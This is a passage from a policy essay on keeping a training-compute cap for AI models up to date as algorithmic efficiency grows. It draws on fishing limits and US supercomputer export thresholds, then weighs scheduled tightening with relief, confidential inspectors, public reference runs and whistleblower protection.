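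A fixed compute cap would loosen much faster than a fishing limit. Ten years of creep at 2% a year produces slack of a factor of 1.22, which a compute cap would reach in about two months if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year. Fisheries managers also have better evidence, because they can see an echo-sounder on a boat and survey the fish separately from the catch. If they act in time, they can often let a stock recover. Most of them still left their limits uncorrected, so it would be risky to rely on officials deciding to lower a compute cap every few months.

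### US export limits on computers

US officials changed their limits on computer exports much more often, though they were raising the limits. The government required a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines could help design weapons. It measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total like training compute.

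Officials raised the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, and then repeatedly after that (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From 1996, officials sorted countries into tiers. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the tier that included China, Russia and India.

| Date of change | Licence needed above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
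| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7× a year. Officials used manufacturers' forecasts to try to keep it ahead of the market. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so officials set the limit at 28,000.

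The forecasts didn't make the limit effective. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that people had already linked ordinary uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the new limit. The rules applied to individual machines, so a buyer could exceed the limit without needing a licence. Regulators could make a similar mistake with a compute cap if they tracked pretraining efficiency closely but left out gains from post-training.

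A law passed in 1997 required the President to send Congress a report justifying any change to the limits on computer exports. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. When the licensing limit rose in August 2000, the increase took effect immediately, but exporters had to keep notifying the government of sales above the old notification level for another six months. By 2006, the President had to report to Congress 60 days before changing the licensing limit. For a compute cap, a 60-day wait would add slack of only a factor of 1.2 if efficiency grew 3× a year, or about 2 if it grew 60× a year.

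Replacing the measure itself took much longer. A study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. GAO recommended a panel of experts in December 2000, and the Department of Commerce convened one in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006.

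The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that made the change, explains that MTOPS overstated some computers' scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. The new measure counts only high-precision calculations. It multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 if the computer has vector processors, which suit many scientific and military problems, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The bureau calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. Officials had considered more rigorous formulas, but these raised problems of definition or required more proprietary data from manufacturers.

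The crude formula remained in use for years. The United States raised the limit based on it again after a report to Congress in June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, and was still revising the related rules in 2023. Regulators choosing an efficiency index might likewise do better with a simple measure they can calculate than with a more accurate one that depends on trade secrets.

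The comparison with a compute cap is limited because the incentives differ. Manufacturers advertised the speed of their chips and wanted to sell more computers, so they had good reason to give officials evidence for a higher limit. Developers would have reason to withhold evidence if it lowered the cap. Six increases in six years are therefore weak evidence of how readily a government would make reductions.

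The increases also came with weak assessments of the danger. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 focused on how easily buyers could get such computers. Officials largely considered which computers they could still control, although the law also called for them to consider which were dangerous. Regulators of a compute cap could come under similar pressure to allow whatever most developers could already train.

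### A tightening schedule with relief

The remaining options change how regulators get their evidence, or what happens when they don't have it. None of them solves every problem.

| Option | More precise? | Faster? | Protects secrets? | Improves incentives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening schedule with relief | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Confidential inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reference runs by a public body | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
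| Protected reporting by staff | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Governments could agree on a series of reductions in advance and relax them only if someone shows that efficiency has grown more slowly than expected. Utility regulators schedule price cuts in a similar way. To match the planning figure of 28× efficiency growth a year, the cap would fall by a factor of 2.3 every three months, from 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after six months. If a measurement then showed that efficiency had grown only 2.4-fold over those six months, regulators could raise the cap to as much as 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

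The schedule shifts the burden of proof from regulators to developers. Under an ordinary indexed cap, the old limit stays in force until regulators can justify a lower one, so a developer benefits when regulators know little. With the schedule, the cap falls unless developers provide evidence against lowering it. The United States and China would already have agreed to the reductions, so either country could use the veto in MIRI's draft only to block relief, not the reductions themselves. The reductions would also take effect without waiting for legislation or notice.

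Developers would probably select evidence that made their progress look slow, such as small-scale tests where a new method hardly helps. Regulators could require all the relevant records before granting a looser cap. A developer that preferred to keep its methods secret could refuse and accept the tighter cap.

The problem is harder with a single cap shared by all developers. If the cap depends on the most efficient developer, one company's proof of slow progress isn't enough, because another may be hiding more efficient methods. One uncooperative developer could then block relief for everyone, perhaps deliberately. Regulators would need a right to inspect all the leading developers, even if the schedule meant they didn't have to use it every time.

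Without relief, three years of reductions at 28× a year would bring the cap below 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Few governments would keep to that schedule without strong evidence that it was necessary, so the process for granting relief would have to work from the start. If efficiency grew faster than 28× a year, the cap would still be too loose, so regulators would need an emergency power to lower it faster than scheduled.

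### Inspectors who report only a number

Inspectors could read a developer's training code and records in confidence and publish only the efficiency factor. Barnett suggests third-party audits, staff interviews and permanent resident inspectors modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Resident inspectors could measure a new method before the developer released a model trained with it, which would remove most of the detection lag.

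Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep mutual distrust. However, reading training code could irreversibly reveal to an inspector how to make a rival's training more efficient, whereas inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build better ones.

A published number might also fail to convince anyone who can't see how the inspectors reached it. This happened in 2006 with the new US export limit for high-performance computers, even inside one government. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials had not documented how they arrived at the limit and had relied on a list of supercomputers whose performance figures came from their owners and makers. Under the new limit, all but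 one of the 29 computers licensed since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

The Department of Commerce replied that the list's organisers checked entries at random and that officials had compared the list with the Department of Defense's own tests. The Department of Defense added that computers become obsolete within three to six years. Both replies were reasonable, but GAO found no step-by-step account that an outside reviewer could follow. A foreign government would have even less reason than GAO to accept an unexplained number.

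Inspectors could make their number more credible by publishing their calculation method before they see any data. Governments could also send two teams, one chosen by each side, to work separately from the same records. If the teams reported 4× and 5×, regulators could use 5× and accept a slightly tighter cap. A gap as wide as 4× to 40× would show that the evidence did not yet support a single figure.

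Competitors can learn something from the efficiency estimate itself, but inspectors could round it. If they always rounded up to the next value on a scale where each value is 1.5 times the last, rounding would make the cap too tight by at most a factor of 1.5, and small discoveries would often leave the rounded figure unchanged.

Confidentiality makes developers less reluctant to share evidence, but they still benefit from a low estimate. They also decide which experiments to run and record, and may never have compared old and new methods near the permitted scale. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even inspectors with good access may end up with a wide range of estimates.

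### Reference runs by a public body

A public body could compare old and new methods itself if developers disclosed them to it in confidence. The cost of compute would probably not be the main obstacle. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of their rated speed, which costs about $2 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $21 million.

Reference runs could greatly narrow the estimate of efficiency growth in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by measuring k, the capability gained from extra compute, more accurately. The k of the original LLaMA models gives growth of 5× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 10×, while the k of Llama 3.1 gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 50×. If reference runs confirmed the original LLaMA value, the estimate's 90th percentile would fall from 28× to about 8.5×, and regulators could allow runs three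 times as large with the same caution. If they confirmed the Llama 3.1 value, the 90th percentile would rise to about 38×.

Measuring k requires runs at several sizes, but adding runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP to one of 10²⁴ raises the total compute by only 11%. More chips would shorten the largest run, but the body would also have to obtain the data and make the developer's code work on its own machines.

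Like the tests in MIRI's draft, the comparison would miss any method a developer kept secret, and the body might then report with great confidence a figure that was too low. Governments would still need inspectors to check what code developers were using.

The body would also hold the best methods of every leading developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Its staff might test the methods together and find a combination more efficient than anything a single company had. They would need that result to set the cap correctly, but if it leaked, every developer could train a stronger model.

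### Protected reporting by staff

Employees may know about a hidden method long before an inspector finds it. Barnett lists whistleblower protections among the minimum transparency measures for AI developers. For a compute cap, those protections would have to cover an employee who tells regulators that a company has understated its efficiency, even if the company's methods are a trade secret and none of its models has caused any harm. The employee would report to the confidential inspectors, so competitors would not learn the method.

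Protecting whistleblowers makes it riskier for a company to understate its efficiency gains, particularly when many people work on a large run. Protection may help less when only a few researchers know how much compute a method saves, since the company could easily guess who reported it. Staff who own shares would also lose money if a report led to a lower cap.

A report is unlikely to give regulators a number they can use. An engineer might truthfully say that a method made training five times as efficient on an internal coding test, even though its effect was much smaller on other abilities or at the scale of the cap. Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may come from people with a grudge. Regulators should use a report to decide where to send inspectors and which method to test next, and change the cap only after they have a measurement. If the developer has applied for relief from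 a tightening schedule, regulators could wait for the inspectors to finish before deciding.
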